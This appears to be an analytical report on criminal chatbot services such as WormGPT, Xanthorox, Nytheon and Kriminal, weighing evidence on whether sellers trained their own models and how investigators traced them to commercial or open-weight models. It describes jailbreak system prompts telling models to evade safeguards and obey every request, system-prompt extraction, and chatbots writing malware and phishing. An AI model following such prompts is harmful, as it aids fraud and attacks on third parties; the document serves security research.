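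This gives sellers a strong reason to claim that they trained their own model. Buyers have little reason to pay a monthly fee for a file they could download in an hour, so a seller has to offer something that appears unavailable elsewhere. Some legal services also hide where their models come from. Lin and colleagues describe a sexual role-play service with over 14,000 active users that renamed two downloaded models as versions of its own.

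The counts are much weaker evidence that no seller has pretrained a model. All three studies searched public pages, and a seller with a valuable private model would have no reason to upload it. A search for modified models would therefore return the same thousands of results however many private criminal models existed. The GitHub figures have the same bias, because most people who publish their code for free don't sell subscriptions.

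Lin and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem by examining working services. They found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored chat and tried to identify the models behind them from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. They succeeded for 65 sites, 52 of which used at least one uncensored open-weight model. This is good evidence about those 65 sites, most of which sold sexual role-play rather than help with crime. The models behind the other 123 sites remain unidentified and could include some that the operators pretrained themselves.

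## Studies of the underground market

Criminal forums are a better place than public repositories to look for a model that a seller trained and kept private. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of the chatbots offered there, *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM application"). They examined 212 services from 2023 and identified eight language models behind them, none of which was a seller's own. OpenAI made four, Anthropic made two, and the other two were altered versions of Meta's free Llama models.

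### What the 212 services were

Of the 212 services, 198 are free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. Users there mostly choose one of the site's models and add a prompt, and the project's page names the model. A seller's private model is unlikely to appear on these sites, just as it is unlikely to appear in the public repositories, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the total.

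The other 14 were commercial services. The researchers searched nine underground forums and marketplaces for 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They used GPT-4 to pick out likely advertisements and checked these by hand, which left 25 listings for the 14 services. They obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples.

| Result | Number | Services |
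|---|---|---|
| Model found in code, network traffic or a hosting page | 4 | BadGPT and XXXGPT (GPT-3.5), Evil-GPT (Davinci-003), WolfGPT (Davinci-002) |
| Model inferred from the service's answers | 3 | EscapeGPT (GPT-3.5), DarkGPT (Davinci-003), FreedomGPT (an altered Llama 2) |
| Only a jailbreak prompt | 2 | CodeGPT, MakerGPT |
| Never obtained | 5 | WormGPT, FraudGPT, BLACKHATGPT, DarkBERT, DarkBARD |

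The researchers could trace seven of the 14 services to a model. Six of the seven used hosted models from OpenAI. The two Davinci models among these were older and would write malicious code without a jailbreak.

To infer a service's underlying model from its answers, the researchers repeatedly sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, with varied settings. The classifier they trained on the 15,114 answers had a precision and recall of 0.87. It could only pick one of these six models, so it would misidentify a model that a seller had trained from scratch. But other evidence supported its result in all three cases. DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's network traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT's code linked to the Llama model.

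OpenAI retired both Davinci models on January 4, 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. This suggests that the three services relied on OpenAI's models, since services with their own models would have kept working.

The five missing services leave a gap in the evidence, because they include the best-known names and a seller with a real private model might be especially careful about customers. The DarkBERT seller backed out when the researchers asked about the product's abilities. But some of the five may have had no model to trace. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes a similar experience with FraudGPT, whose seller asked for cryptocurrency but had no working product.

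Nine services are also a small sample. If one criminal service in five ran on its seller's own model, a random sample of nine would include no such service about 13% of the time. The study is good evidence that such models were not the norm in 2023, but it can't show that none existed.

### How well the services worked

Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services 31 malicious requests, three times each. EscapeGPT was best at writing code. Two-thirds of its programs compiled, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus tools, flagged none of those. Only 5% of XXXGPT's programs compiled and escaped detection. WolfGPT was best at writing phishing emails. All of its emails were readable, and two-thirds got past a spam filter.

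All of the services failed at harder tasks. When the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-center software, 22 of the programs compiled but none worked. The researchers also showed phishing emails to 83 people, who recognized 78% of those from the services but only 69% of those written before GPT-3.5. The emails had no sender addresses, which normally help readers, so the percentages may not match real life. The models tested were from 2022 and 2023, and a service built on a current model would presumably do much better.

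Higher prices didn't reliably mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and EscapeGPT about $65, and both used GPT-3.5, but BadGPT scored lower on every measure, probably because of differences in their prompts or settings. Since two services with the same model can perform so differently, a customer can't tell from the quality of the answers whether the seller made the model.

### What criminals discuss and what they use

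More recent research has found a similar market with newer models. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analyzed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites. About 77% were about getting around the restrictions on public models and 22% were about uncensored models. BI.ZONE classed about 30% of the uncensored products as public models with preset prompts and 70% as open models with further training. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves none for models trained from scratch, but the company doesn't explain in its summary how it determined each product's origin.

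Posts are a poor measure of market share because a jailbreak that stops working after a few days generates more discussion than a downloaded model that keeps working. They are more useful as evidence of what people are trying to build. BI.ZONE found developers looking to hire specialists who could train models further on malware source code and descriptions of exploits. These developers are willing to pay for a criminal model, but they plan to build on someone else's model rather than train one from scratch.

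For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas used a much larger archive of cybercrime forums kept at the University of Cambridge. They analyzed 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read more than 3,000 of them closely, and added a sample up to July 2026. Forum members discussing criminal chatbots mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using these services successfully. Interest fell after early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, and in 2026 many adopted Claude for ordinary programming.

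Hughes and colleagues also write that essentially nobody in the underground could develop a frontier model. This is an assumption they take from earlier research on how cybercriminals innovate, not a finding from the forums. It also doesn't rule out a small model like Puro-2B, which cost $6,900 in computing. Their archive covers forums that anyone can join, but not invitation-only groups. They argue that a real breakthrough would have led to tools and services for sale on the open forums by now. That is convincing for a product that needs customers, but less so for a model that a gang keeps for its own use.

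Chat logs are better evidence of what criminals use. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of logs that attackers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had accidentally left exposed online. The attackers used "mostly closed AI models", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, and some appeared to be using stolen company accounts. At least one attacker switched to an uncensored model after a mainstream one refused, and the new model did the work.

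The way Cisco Talos found the logs overrepresents closed models, though. Cloud-based tools leave these logs behind, so the sample probably misses attackers who run a model on their own machines. It also misses anyone careful enough not to expose their logs. Talos gives no count by model, so the study shows that criminals do serious work with commercial models but not what share of them do.

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, based on a sample of forum posts, instead describes a lasting shift toward uncensored open-weight models, which users find more predictable and can run privately. This finding and Talos's could both be true, since people who prefer local models would rarely appear in Talos's logs. In both samples, criminals mostly use models that somebody else trained.

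### How long a trained model would take to pay for itself

Lin and colleagues could estimate one seller's income. They found a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that WormGPT used for sales and counted 84 incoming payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The payments came to $28,325, or about $15,965 a month. A seller's break-even time is:

months = training cost ÷ (monthly revenue − monthly running costs)

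At $2 per GPU-hour, training the 8-billion-parameter model costs $1 million in computing. WormGPT's income would repay that in 5.2 years if the service cost nothing to run, sales stayed steady, the training run worked the first time and nobody needed a salary. Renting one H100 to serve customers, at almost $2,000 a month, would raise this to six years. At the October 2026 rental price, training costs $1.4 million and the repayment time rises to more than eight years. The same income would repay the cost of the $20,000 model in well under two months, even with the rented GPU, but that model is weaker than models anyone can download for free.

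WormGPT is an atypical service because it got an unusual amount of press. Its developers announced its closure in August 2023, according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, but payments were still arriving in September. Since the researchers paid and got nothing, some of this income may have come from buyers who knew the name but received no product.

Other services may earn much more. Group-IB, a security company, reported at least three sellers of criminal language models charging $30 to $200 a month, with more than 1,000 users. TechRadar's *Weaponized AI could be the biggest security threat facing your business* attributes the number of users to the sellers. In their later study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that reported paying $19.99 a month or more for Muah.AI, the sexual role-play service that renamed two downloaded models. Those reports were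 collected since September 2023, and the real number of paying users is somewhere between 183 and the service's 14,000 or so active users.

The table ignores running costs. Its last column uses the $20 million that Arcee spent on Trinity Large and three smaller models.

| Assumed income | Per month | $20,000 model | $1 million model | $20 million project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 subscribers at $19.99 | $3,658 | 5.5 months | 23 years | Over 400 years |
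| WormGPT in summer 2023 | $15,965 | 1.3 months | 5.2 years | 104 years |
| 1,000 subscribers at $30 | $30,000 | 20 days | 2.8 years | 56 years |
| 1,000 subscribers at $200 | $200,000 | 3 days | 5 months | 8.3 years |
| 14,000 subscribers at $19.99 | $279,860 | 2 days | 3.6 months | 6 years |

If Group-IB's 1,000 users were split evenly among three sellers, each seller would need 15 months to eight years to repay $1 million. But a very successful service could repay it within half a year, so the break-even time alone doesn't rule out a seller's claim. A competitive model on Arcee's scale looks unaffordable even at the highest income in the table.

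A seller can offer a service without pretraining a model, so pretraining is profitable only if it brings in more extra income than it costs. Criminal services often don't last long. Of the nine that Lin and colleagues obtained in 2023, only four still worked in March 2024. If a service lasts a year, a seller who spent $1 million on training would have to earn about $83,000 a month more than with a free model to recover the cost. That would take about 830 additional customers paying $100 a month, all of whom would have to choose this model over better ones.

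The model would also lose value quickly. If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, a competitor could train an equally good one three years later for about $11,000.

A seller would need only 17 additional customers for a year to recover the $20,000 spent on the model. The words "trained from scratch" could conceivably attract that many. But unless customers can check the claim, a seller could attract the same number by lying, without spending the $20,000.

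### Why sellers claim to own a model

Sellers' most obvious reason for claiming a model as their own is that they can charge more for a product nobody else has. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which were only jailbreak prompts, cost 10 tokens of a forum's own currency. XXXGPT was also a jailbreak prompt, added to GPT-3.5, but its seller advertised "a revolutionary service" and charged $90 a month. ChatGPT's free version also used GPT-3.5 at the time. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* still found sellers repackaging public models at inflated prices. These examples don't prove that claiming ownership raises the price, since XXXGPT was also better advertised than its cheaper rivals.

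Sellers also commonly promise privacy and reduced logging, according to Rapid7. The provider behind a wrapper may record every request, a serious drawback for a customer planning a crime. The seller of Nytheon AI advertised an 80-billion-parameter model that ran "fully offline", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'*, but the product combined free models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. If the seller did run them on private machines, the customer got the same privacy as with a model trained from scratch, though the seller could read every request in either case.

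Customers also worry that the service will disappear, as three of the 2023 services did when OpenAI retired two models. A seller who claims to own the model seems safe from this, which helps sell long subscriptions, but a downloaded model would be just as safe. Pretraining adds exclusivity, which customers cannot easily check.

Customers who care most about privacy and reliability can run a free model themselves, and ReliaQuest found forum threads devoted to ranking these models. Others pay for access to the best commercial models. One forum member claimed to have paid $500 for a less restricted account meant for verified security professionals, and a seller raised the price of such accounts from $140 to $600. If these offers are real, some criminals will pay far more for a good model that they know the seller didn't make than for a typical criminal chatbot.

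### Whether buyers believe the claims

Many forum members doubt sellers' claims about these models. Sophos reports that when XXXGPT went on sale in 2023, one member asked whether it was just a jailbroken prompt. Lin and colleagues later found that it essentially was. Another member tried the demonstration version and still got refusals. Elsewhere, a member warned others against paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks", and several buyers called WormGPT a scam. When WormGPT's developers closed it, they wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

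Experienced forum members also seem to doubt that anyone has built something better. ReliaQuest describes a thread on a Russian-language forum in which someone asked why nobody had made a capable "AI hacker". Those who replied blamed the limits of current models and said the work would take far more money than most criminals have.

Sophos looked at only four forums and doesn't consider them representative. People who post skeptical comments may also be more knowledgeable than those who pay. WormGPT received 84 payments in under two months despite the doubts, and its name still attracts people. According to SOCRadar, someone claimed in February 2026 to have leaked the details of more than 19,000 users of a website that used the name. SOCRadar considers such sites either wrappers or scams. The leak is unconfirmed, and many of those users may never have paid.

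Buyers only need to expect the model to answer, whether or not they believe the seller trained it. But they seem unwilling to pay much for that. Lin and colleagues found WormGPT offered for €109 a month in 2023, and ReliaQuest found a copycat in 2026 for $15 or $50, depending on the plan. Even at $50, a seller who had spent $1 million on computing to train a model would need 20,000 monthly payments to recover it.

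## Investigations of individual services

Security researchers and journalists have examined several criminal chatbot services to find out where their models came from, which customers can't easily check. None found a model that the seller had pretrained. Their methods range from reading a service's source code to asking the chatbot what it is, so some findings are much better supported than others.

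### How investigators identify a model

The company that hosts a model has the best evidence of whether a service uses it, because its records show which account sent a request and which model answered. But it can't see services that run downloaded weights on their own machines, and it publishes only what it chooses to.

Leaked source code is about equally good evidence, and it also works for downloaded models. To function, the program on a service's server must contain the name or address of the model it uses. However, a leak shows the service at only one moment, and readers have to trust whoever examined the code that it is genuine.

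Front-end code, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser, is easier to get because the site sends it to every visitor. It often contains model names for menus and settings. These names show which models the operators set up at some point. They don't prove which model answers a given request, since the server decides that, and some entries may be outdated.

A disclosed system prompt is weaker evidence because investigators obtain it by getting the chatbot to repeat its instructions, and a chatbot can generate false but plausible ones. If the same text appears in several separate conversations, it is probably real, but it may not mention the underlying model.

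A chatbot's own statement about which model it runs on is the weakest evidence. A model can't inspect its own weights, its operator can tell it what to answer, and even ordinary chatbots sometimes name the wrong company as their developer.

A seller's statements about a model are hard to rank as evidence because their reliability depends on the seller's interests. A claim that the model is original is weak evidence, but an admission that someone else built it is stronger because it makes the product look less special.

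### WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on the English-language forum HackForums. The seller called it "my newest creation" and presented it as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2023) used old forum posts and social media accounts to trace the seller to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who talked to him willingly. The programmer said the service had used GPT-J, a free model that never had safety training, since its launch.

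The programmer conceded that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" and said its advantage was a large dataset. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained GPT-J further on confidential data, much of it about malware. If so, the creator did some real work to modify an existing model. But nobody seems to have published the data, the weights or any test that would confirm the extra training or even the use of GPT-J. The security company SlashNext did get WormGPT to write a scam email and found it persuasive, which is some evidence of the model's quality but not of its origin. Lin and colleagues paid for access but never received it.

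The programmer isn't an ideal source, either. According to the interview, WormGPT blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, but shortly before, the seller's forum account had been promising malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. The programmer also declined to discuss where the models came from. The announcement that closed the service compared it to ChatGPT without restrictions, which may have been a figure of speech or may mean that WormGPT was a wrapper.

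The seller's admission that the service used GPT-J is more believable than a boast, because it told customers they could get the underlying model for free. However, it would also have been a convenient lie for someone reselling ChatGPT, since OpenAI can close a reseller's account but nobody can withdraw GPT-J from use. In either case, the seller had not pretrained the model.

### Two WormGPT successors

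After WormGPT closed in August 2023, other sellers used the name for their own chatbots. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) examined two of them for the network security company Cato Networks to find out whether criminals had started training their own models. An account called xzin0vich had advertised one on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024, and an account called keanu had advertised the other in February 2025. Both ran inside the messaging app Telegram, and Simonovich got access to them.

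When questioned, keanu's chatbot replied that it ran on Grok and disclosed a system prompt telling the model to get around its safeguards. A few days later the prompt had changed and included new instructions against revealing it, so the seller had probably noticed the attempts. The changing prompt suggests that the service was probably a wrapper, but the evidence that it used Grok is mainly the chatbot's own reply.

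The evidence about xzin0vich's chatbot is somewhat better. Its system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, and included an instruction not to answer the way the standard version would. A seller has little reason to write this for any other model. Simonovich recognized that the line could still be a decoy or left over from an earlier version, but the chatbot also reported two active experts per token and eight key-value heads (part of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another), and both details fit Mixtral.

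Simonovich concluded with "high confidence" that the model was Mixtral. The system prompt alone makes that likely. The technical details are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can only repeat such numbers from its training text or its instructions. Eight key-value heads are also common, and Meta's Llama 3 models have eight too. Simonovich also thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal data, but published no evidence of that.

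xAI or Mistral could have settled the matter for any traffic that went through their own computers. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that neither company answered repeated requests for comment. Mistral might have had nothing to look up, since anyone can run Mixtral on a private server.

### Nytheon

Simonovich had stronger evidence about Nytheon, the service whose seller advertised an 80-billion-parameter model running offline. *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (2025) describes a review of the site's code and network traffic, which also produced a list of models from the server. All six were versions of free models:

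| Name on Nytheon | Original model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nytheon R1 | Reka AI's Reka Flash 3 | 20.9 billion |
| Nytheon Coder | Meta's Llama 3.2 | 18.4 billion |
| Nytheon Vision | Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision | 9.8 billion |
| Nytheon AI | Meta's Llama 3 | About 8 billion |
| Nytheon GMA | Google's Gemma 3 | 4.3 billion |
| Nytheon Coder R1 | Alibaba's Qwen2 | 1.8 billion |

Together, these models have only about 63 billion parameters, and the seller did little to adapt them. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, the file behind Nytheon Coder was a version of Llama that somebody had originally altered for uncensored fiction and role-play. Five of the six models shared a system prompt of about 1,000 tokens instructing them to comply with every request. The operators left the Llama 3 model almost unchanged, and Simonovich thought they used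 it when they needed to look legitimate.

The list shows which models the server has available, but it may be incomplete, because the site's code could also forward requests to outside models. An operator could also rename a file, though someone with a valuable private model would be unlikely to disguise it as a free one. Infosecurity Magazine also described Nytheon as a collection of other people's models, but it named DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta as the sources, and only Meta appears in the table. The operators may have changed their selection between the two examinations, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

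According to Simonovich, criminals use free models because pretraining can cost tens of millions of dollars. Arcee's $20 million is in line with that cost, but Simonovich doesn't report asking the operators about their reasons.

### Xanthorox

The developer of Xanthorox announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025. The developer said that Xanthorox had its own models, unlike WormGPT and EvilGPT, which had relied on other people's. It supposedly ran on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

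The press repeated the claim that Xanthorox doesn't rely on existing models before anyone had tested it. On April 7, 2025, the day SlashNext published a report on Xanthorox, SiliconANGLE's *Xanthorox AI emerges as a new malicious threat in cybercrime communities* (2025) stated that the service "abandons reliance on existing foundation models altogether". The article attributes some claims to the developers but presents others as fact, including that five purpose-built models work independently of outside systems. It also quotes the founder of another security company, who was impressed by the technical design, but it doesn't describe any test of where the models came from.

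Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* was more careful, reporting that nobody interviewed could confirm that the developer had built Xanthorox from scratch. On Telegram, the developer had admitted to using versions of Claude and DeepSeek and to struggling with limited hardware. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so anyone using Claude depends on somebody else's servers. By then, the developer had sold at least 13 subscriptions and had raised the price from $200 to $300 a month. At the higher price, 13 subscriptions would bring in $3,900 a month and take more than 21 years to repay $1 million in training costs.

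Sancho and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro then got access to the chatbot. It wrote good malicious code, with comments and instructions. The developer had advertised a model trained on the latest data, but the chatbot had no information about fairly recent security flaws. Its internet search option only returned an error message. These results contradict the advertising, but they don't show which model the chatbot used.

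The researchers then asked the chatbot for its system prompt, and it output it without refusing. The same text, which included a jailbreak, came back several times, sometimes when they hadn't asked for it, so it is very likely the real prompt. When they asked what data the developer had used for further training, the chatbot described material about having no limits and playing a character. Sancho and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had served mainly to install a jailbreak. But a model can't look up its training data, so the chatbot may have been rephrasing its system prompt.

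When Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox about its underlying model, the chatbot's answers repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. The answers also gave a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 72,000 tokens, from which the researchers inferred that the model was Gemini Pro 1.0. This is the weakest step in their analysis, because the number may be a hallucination, and an operator can set a limit below what the model allows. The number also doesn't match the Gemini 1.0 models, which had a window of about 32,000 tokens. The researchers thought it might be just as likely that Xanthorox switched between several models.

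Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which replied that Xanthorox "was accessing our models in clear violation" of its rules. This is far better evidence than any of the chatbot's answers, because Google can check its own records. But Google confirmed only the access. It didn't specify a version of Gemini, mention any extra training, or establish that Gemini had produced the answers Trend Micro received.

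Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox was "not a custom AI" and ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini. The developer had connected these to free, open-source software for chatting, coding and hacking. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had identified.

Google's finding about Gemini is about as certain as such findings can be, particularly because the company was admitting that a criminal service had misused its product. Its other findings are somewhat less certain. Google can't see requests sent to its competitors and doesn't explain how it identified the other products, although the developer's remarks about Claude and DeepSeek support its findings. Google also couldn't rule out from its records that one of the five advertised models was the developer's own. There is no sign that it was, and a developer who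 had pretrained a useful model would presumably have needed Gemini less.

Xanthorox's developer falsely claimed not to depend on outside providers, though the version of Gemini it used remains unknown. The service may never have relied on a single model. The developer mentioned Claude and DeepSeek in early 2025, the chatbot's later answers named Gemini, and Google found several products in use at once. One would expect this if the developer used any model that worked and was still accessible through an open account.

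### Kriminal

Kriminal's operators denied that their service was a jailbreak around another company's model, but the code that its website sends to visitors' browsers contradicted this. ThreatDown published an analysis of that code in August 2026. The code listed suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators add credit to their accounts. It described Grok as the main engine for all chats and listed Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, both through the marketplace OpenRouter, for specialist tasks. A separate part of the code offered Claude for long documents.

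ThreatDown also asked the chatbot which model it was, and it answered Grok 4. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that the researchers considered the Grok finding their most defensible, because two separate methods had led to it. Only the code supports the finding about Claude, and the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access.

The code and the chatbot's answers both point to xAI, but the code lists several Grok 3 models, while the chatbot's answers named Grok 4. The operators may have switched models without updating the list, or the chatbot may have been wrong. The operators also control both the code and the chatbot. ThreatDown concedes this about the chatbot's answers, which it calls "suggestive, not evidence". But operators who advertise their independence have no obvious reason to put xAI's name and a link to its billing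 page in their own code, so the service very probably does use Grok. ThreatDown's account doesn't include records from xAI, which would remove the remaining doubt.

Kriminal's website claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or only eight messages per user. These figures could be inflated, but even if they are accurate, a business of that size would have trouble paying for a training run.

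### A leaked service with a Mistral model

On December 1, 2026, Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study of AI and security that included an analysis of leaked source code from a service its sellers had passed off as a specialized hacking AI. According to Kommersant, the researchers found that the service used an open-weight Mistral model with a system prompt telling it to act like an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on publicly available cybersecurity articles.

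The sellers had also advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways into a computer over a network, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their form to avoid detection. According to SecurityLab, neither function existed. Source code is especially useful for establishing this, because an outside tester who can't get a function to work, as happened with Xanthorox's internet search, may not be able to tell whether it is broken or was never written.

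More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200 had paid. WormGPT's developer claimed a similar number of customers. Prices for such services ranged from $60 to $700. Even if all 200 customers had paid $700 once, the total would have been $140,000, a tenth of the computing cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model at the October rental price.

Neither news report names the service, and both rely on the researchers' own account, so they count as one source. Outsiders can't check whether the leaked code is genuine or how old it is. The model's version is uncertain. The Russian technology site CNews filed its article under the keyword "Mistral-7B", which would mean a 2023 model small enough to run on a gaming PC, but a keyword is weak evidence. This is the only case here in which investigators could read a service's source code instead of relying on what it exposed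 to visitors.

### Services whose model nobody has identified

For several other services, the only information about the model comes from the seller. The security company Resecurity found DIG AI on the dark web in September 2025. According to Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), the service's author announced that it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo". OpenAI has released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but no model with exactly that name.

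Resecurity's tests raise some doubt about the author's statement. Some tasks, such as disguising large blocks of code, took three to five minutes, which the company saw as a sign of limited computing resources. Such delays would be surprising for one of OpenAI's Turbo models and fit a downloaded model on an overloaded machine better, although a long queue could also explain them. The service can also generate images, so it must use at least one other model. Although the author's statement is an admission, naming a famous chatbot also helps to sell the product.

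MessiahGPT's operator claims to have trained it from scratch. eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* reports that researchers at the security company Trellix found it advertised on BreachForums. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes the market it belongs to. The operator lists unrestricted manuals, dark-web archives, leaked documents and raw internet text among the training material. The model supposedly never went through the post-training that commercial companies use to make models refuse harmful requests. Red Sky Alliance adds that the advertised design is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, 16 of them active for each token.

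Some of this is more plausible than the usual sales pitch. A model does need a lot of ordinary internet text, and this operator at least claims to have used some. The design is also normal. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models have 128 experts, though they use four and eight per token, respectively. But anyone could have copied such numbers from a public description and changed one. The number of experts also doesn't determine a model's size, so it isn't enough to estimate the cost of training.

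Trellix could not verify the model's design, training data or performance. According to Paubox, the service was online when researchers examined it, so some model was presumably behind it. Paubox also argues that the service differs from earlier ones because no AI company could shut it down. That is an advantage only if the operator really runs the model, which nobody has checked. The coverage is still better than Xanthorox's was in April 2025, because these outlets tell readers that the specifications are only claims.

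Even less information is available about two other services, GhostGPT and Luciferus. SC Media reports that GhostGPT is suspected of using either a jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-weight model, but those two options cover most of the possibilities. There seems to be no published examination of the model behind Luciferus.

### The search for a model trained from scratch

No published investigation appears to have shown that a criminal service runs a model its seller pretrained. MessiahGPT seems to be the only recent service whose seller explicitly claims to have pretrained its model and whose claim nobody has disproved. There may well be others, since nobody has examined every service on every forum.

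Some sources use wording that suggests criminals trained models from scratch. Cisco Talos, for example, writes that enterprising criminals "have developed their own LLMs without restrictions" and names GhostGPT, WormGPT, DarkGPT, DarkestGPT and FraudGPT. Talos probably meant that criminals had developed their own products, since it gives no evidence that anyone pretrained a model. There is also evidence against training from scratch for three of the five services. WormGPT's developer named GPT-J as its base model, Lin and colleagues found that DarkGPT used OpenAI's Davinci-003, and Talos's own researchers found that FraudGPT's seller had no working product.

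Red Hot Cyber describes a repository of system prompts taken from criminal chatbots. Many of the prompts had a similar structure. Sellers changed the name and the interface but kept a commercial model or a crudely retrained open one underneath, which is consistent with the individual cases. The prompts are good evidence that sellers copy each other, but weaker evidence about the models, because a seller could put the same kind of prompt in front of any model.

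### Which services get exposed

This section includes technical findings about the models behind six services: the two WormGPT successors, Nytheon, Xanthorox, Kriminal and the leaked service. With the seven services that Lin and colleagues traced in 2023, the total is 13, which is still a small sample. If one criminal service in five ran on its seller's own model, a random sample of 13 would include no such service about 5% of the time. A security expert quoted by The Record put the number of uncensored models on the dark web in the hundreds.

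These services also weren't picked at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Investigators succeed most often with careless sellers. Xanthorox's developer ran a public YouTube channel and didn't stop the chatbot from reciting its instructions. Kriminal's operators sent their list of suppliers to every visitor. Someone capable of pretraining a competitive model would probably be a better engineer than these sellers and might protect the service better. They might also sell only to a few trusted customers, which would make it hard for researchers to get access.

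The methods add to this bias because they identify a model by finding a known name. If investigators examined a service with an original model, they would find an unfamiliar file, a prompt that mentioned no company, and a chatbot that, when asked what it was, gave its brand name or a wrong answer. They could report only that they hadn't identified the model, and a security company is less likely to publish that than a finding that a criminal chatbot runs on Grok. Any service with an original model would therefore probably be one whose model hasn't been identified or one that nobody has written about.

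A seller who had pretrained a model would benefit from proving it, and could do so with material that no reseller has, such as copies of the weights from different stages of training. None of the sellers in these cases is known to have offered such material. Criminals may fear that it could help the police find them, but the sellers of Xanthorox and WormGPT did not avoid publicity.

Security companies benefit from attention too. SlashNext sells phishing protection, and SiliconANGLE's article about Xanthorox included a paragraph on how SlashNext's products would help. Simonovich's reports recommend Cato's products, and Trend Micro's report mentions a filter the company sells to service providers. These companies therefore have a reason to make criminal chatbots sound dangerous, and the chatbots' sellers can profit when they do. According to Scientific American, Xanthorox's online store cited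 SlashNext's post as if it were an endorsement.

Cato, Trend Micro and ThreatDown had good reason to report a criminal model built from scratch if they had found one, because it would have been a much bigger story than another wrapper. This makes their negative findings more believable. The same incentive makes reports based only on a seller's advertising less reliable, because the more impressive story is also easier to write.

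The table lists the services in order of the evidence about their models, starting with the best:

| Service | What the seller offered | Best evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox (2024–2026) | Custom-built models on dedicated servers | Google's records | Several outside products, including Gemini | Version unknown, other products less certain |
| Unnamed service (2026) | Specialized hacking AI | Leaked source code | Open-weight Mistral model | Outsiders can't check the leak |
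| Nytheon (2025) | An 80-billion-parameter model, fully offline | Site code and a model list from the server | Six free models | List may be incomplete |
| Kriminal (2026) | "Not a jailbreak" around another company's model | Front-end code | Mainly Grok, with other models | No confirmation from xAI, versions disagree |
| xzin0vich's WormGPT (2024) | Uncensored chatbot | System prompt that mentions Mixtral | Probably Mixtral | Could be a leftover or a decoy |
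| keanu's WormGPT (2025) | Uncensored chatbot | Chatbot's own word | Probably Grok | No confirmation from xAI |
| WormGPT (2023) | The seller's "newest creation" | Developer's admission | GPT-J, perhaps with further training | Nobody examined the model |
| DIG AI (2025) | Uncensored assistant | Author's statement | "ChatGPT Turbo" | Slow responses raise doubts |
| GhostGPT | Chatbot for criminals | Suspicion only | Jailbroken ChatGPT or an open-weight model | No published proof |
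| MessiahGPT (2026) | A model trained from scratch | Operator's claim | Unknown | Trellix couldn't verify it |
| Luciferus | Chatbot for criminals | None published | Unknown | No published examination |

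## Tests that identify the model behind a service

Investigators without leaked code or a provider's records can question a chatbot and compare its answers with those of known models. If they obtain the weights, they can compare those too. Researchers have designed many provenance tests, which check whether a model is the same as another or was built from it. Most are meant for companies that suspect a rival of copying their model, or for customers who suspect a reseller of substituting a cheaper one, but investigators can also use them on criminal chatbots.

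### Why chatbots misstate their identity

A chatbot can reliably give its own name only if its training text or its system prompt contained that name. The operator writes the system prompt and can put any name there.

Many models give a wrong name even without such an instruction. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that only a few models, mostly open-weight ones, could name themselves, and these usually gave just the family name. Only one, an early Mistral chat model, gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind, and a Falcon model from the United Arab Emirates named OpenAI.

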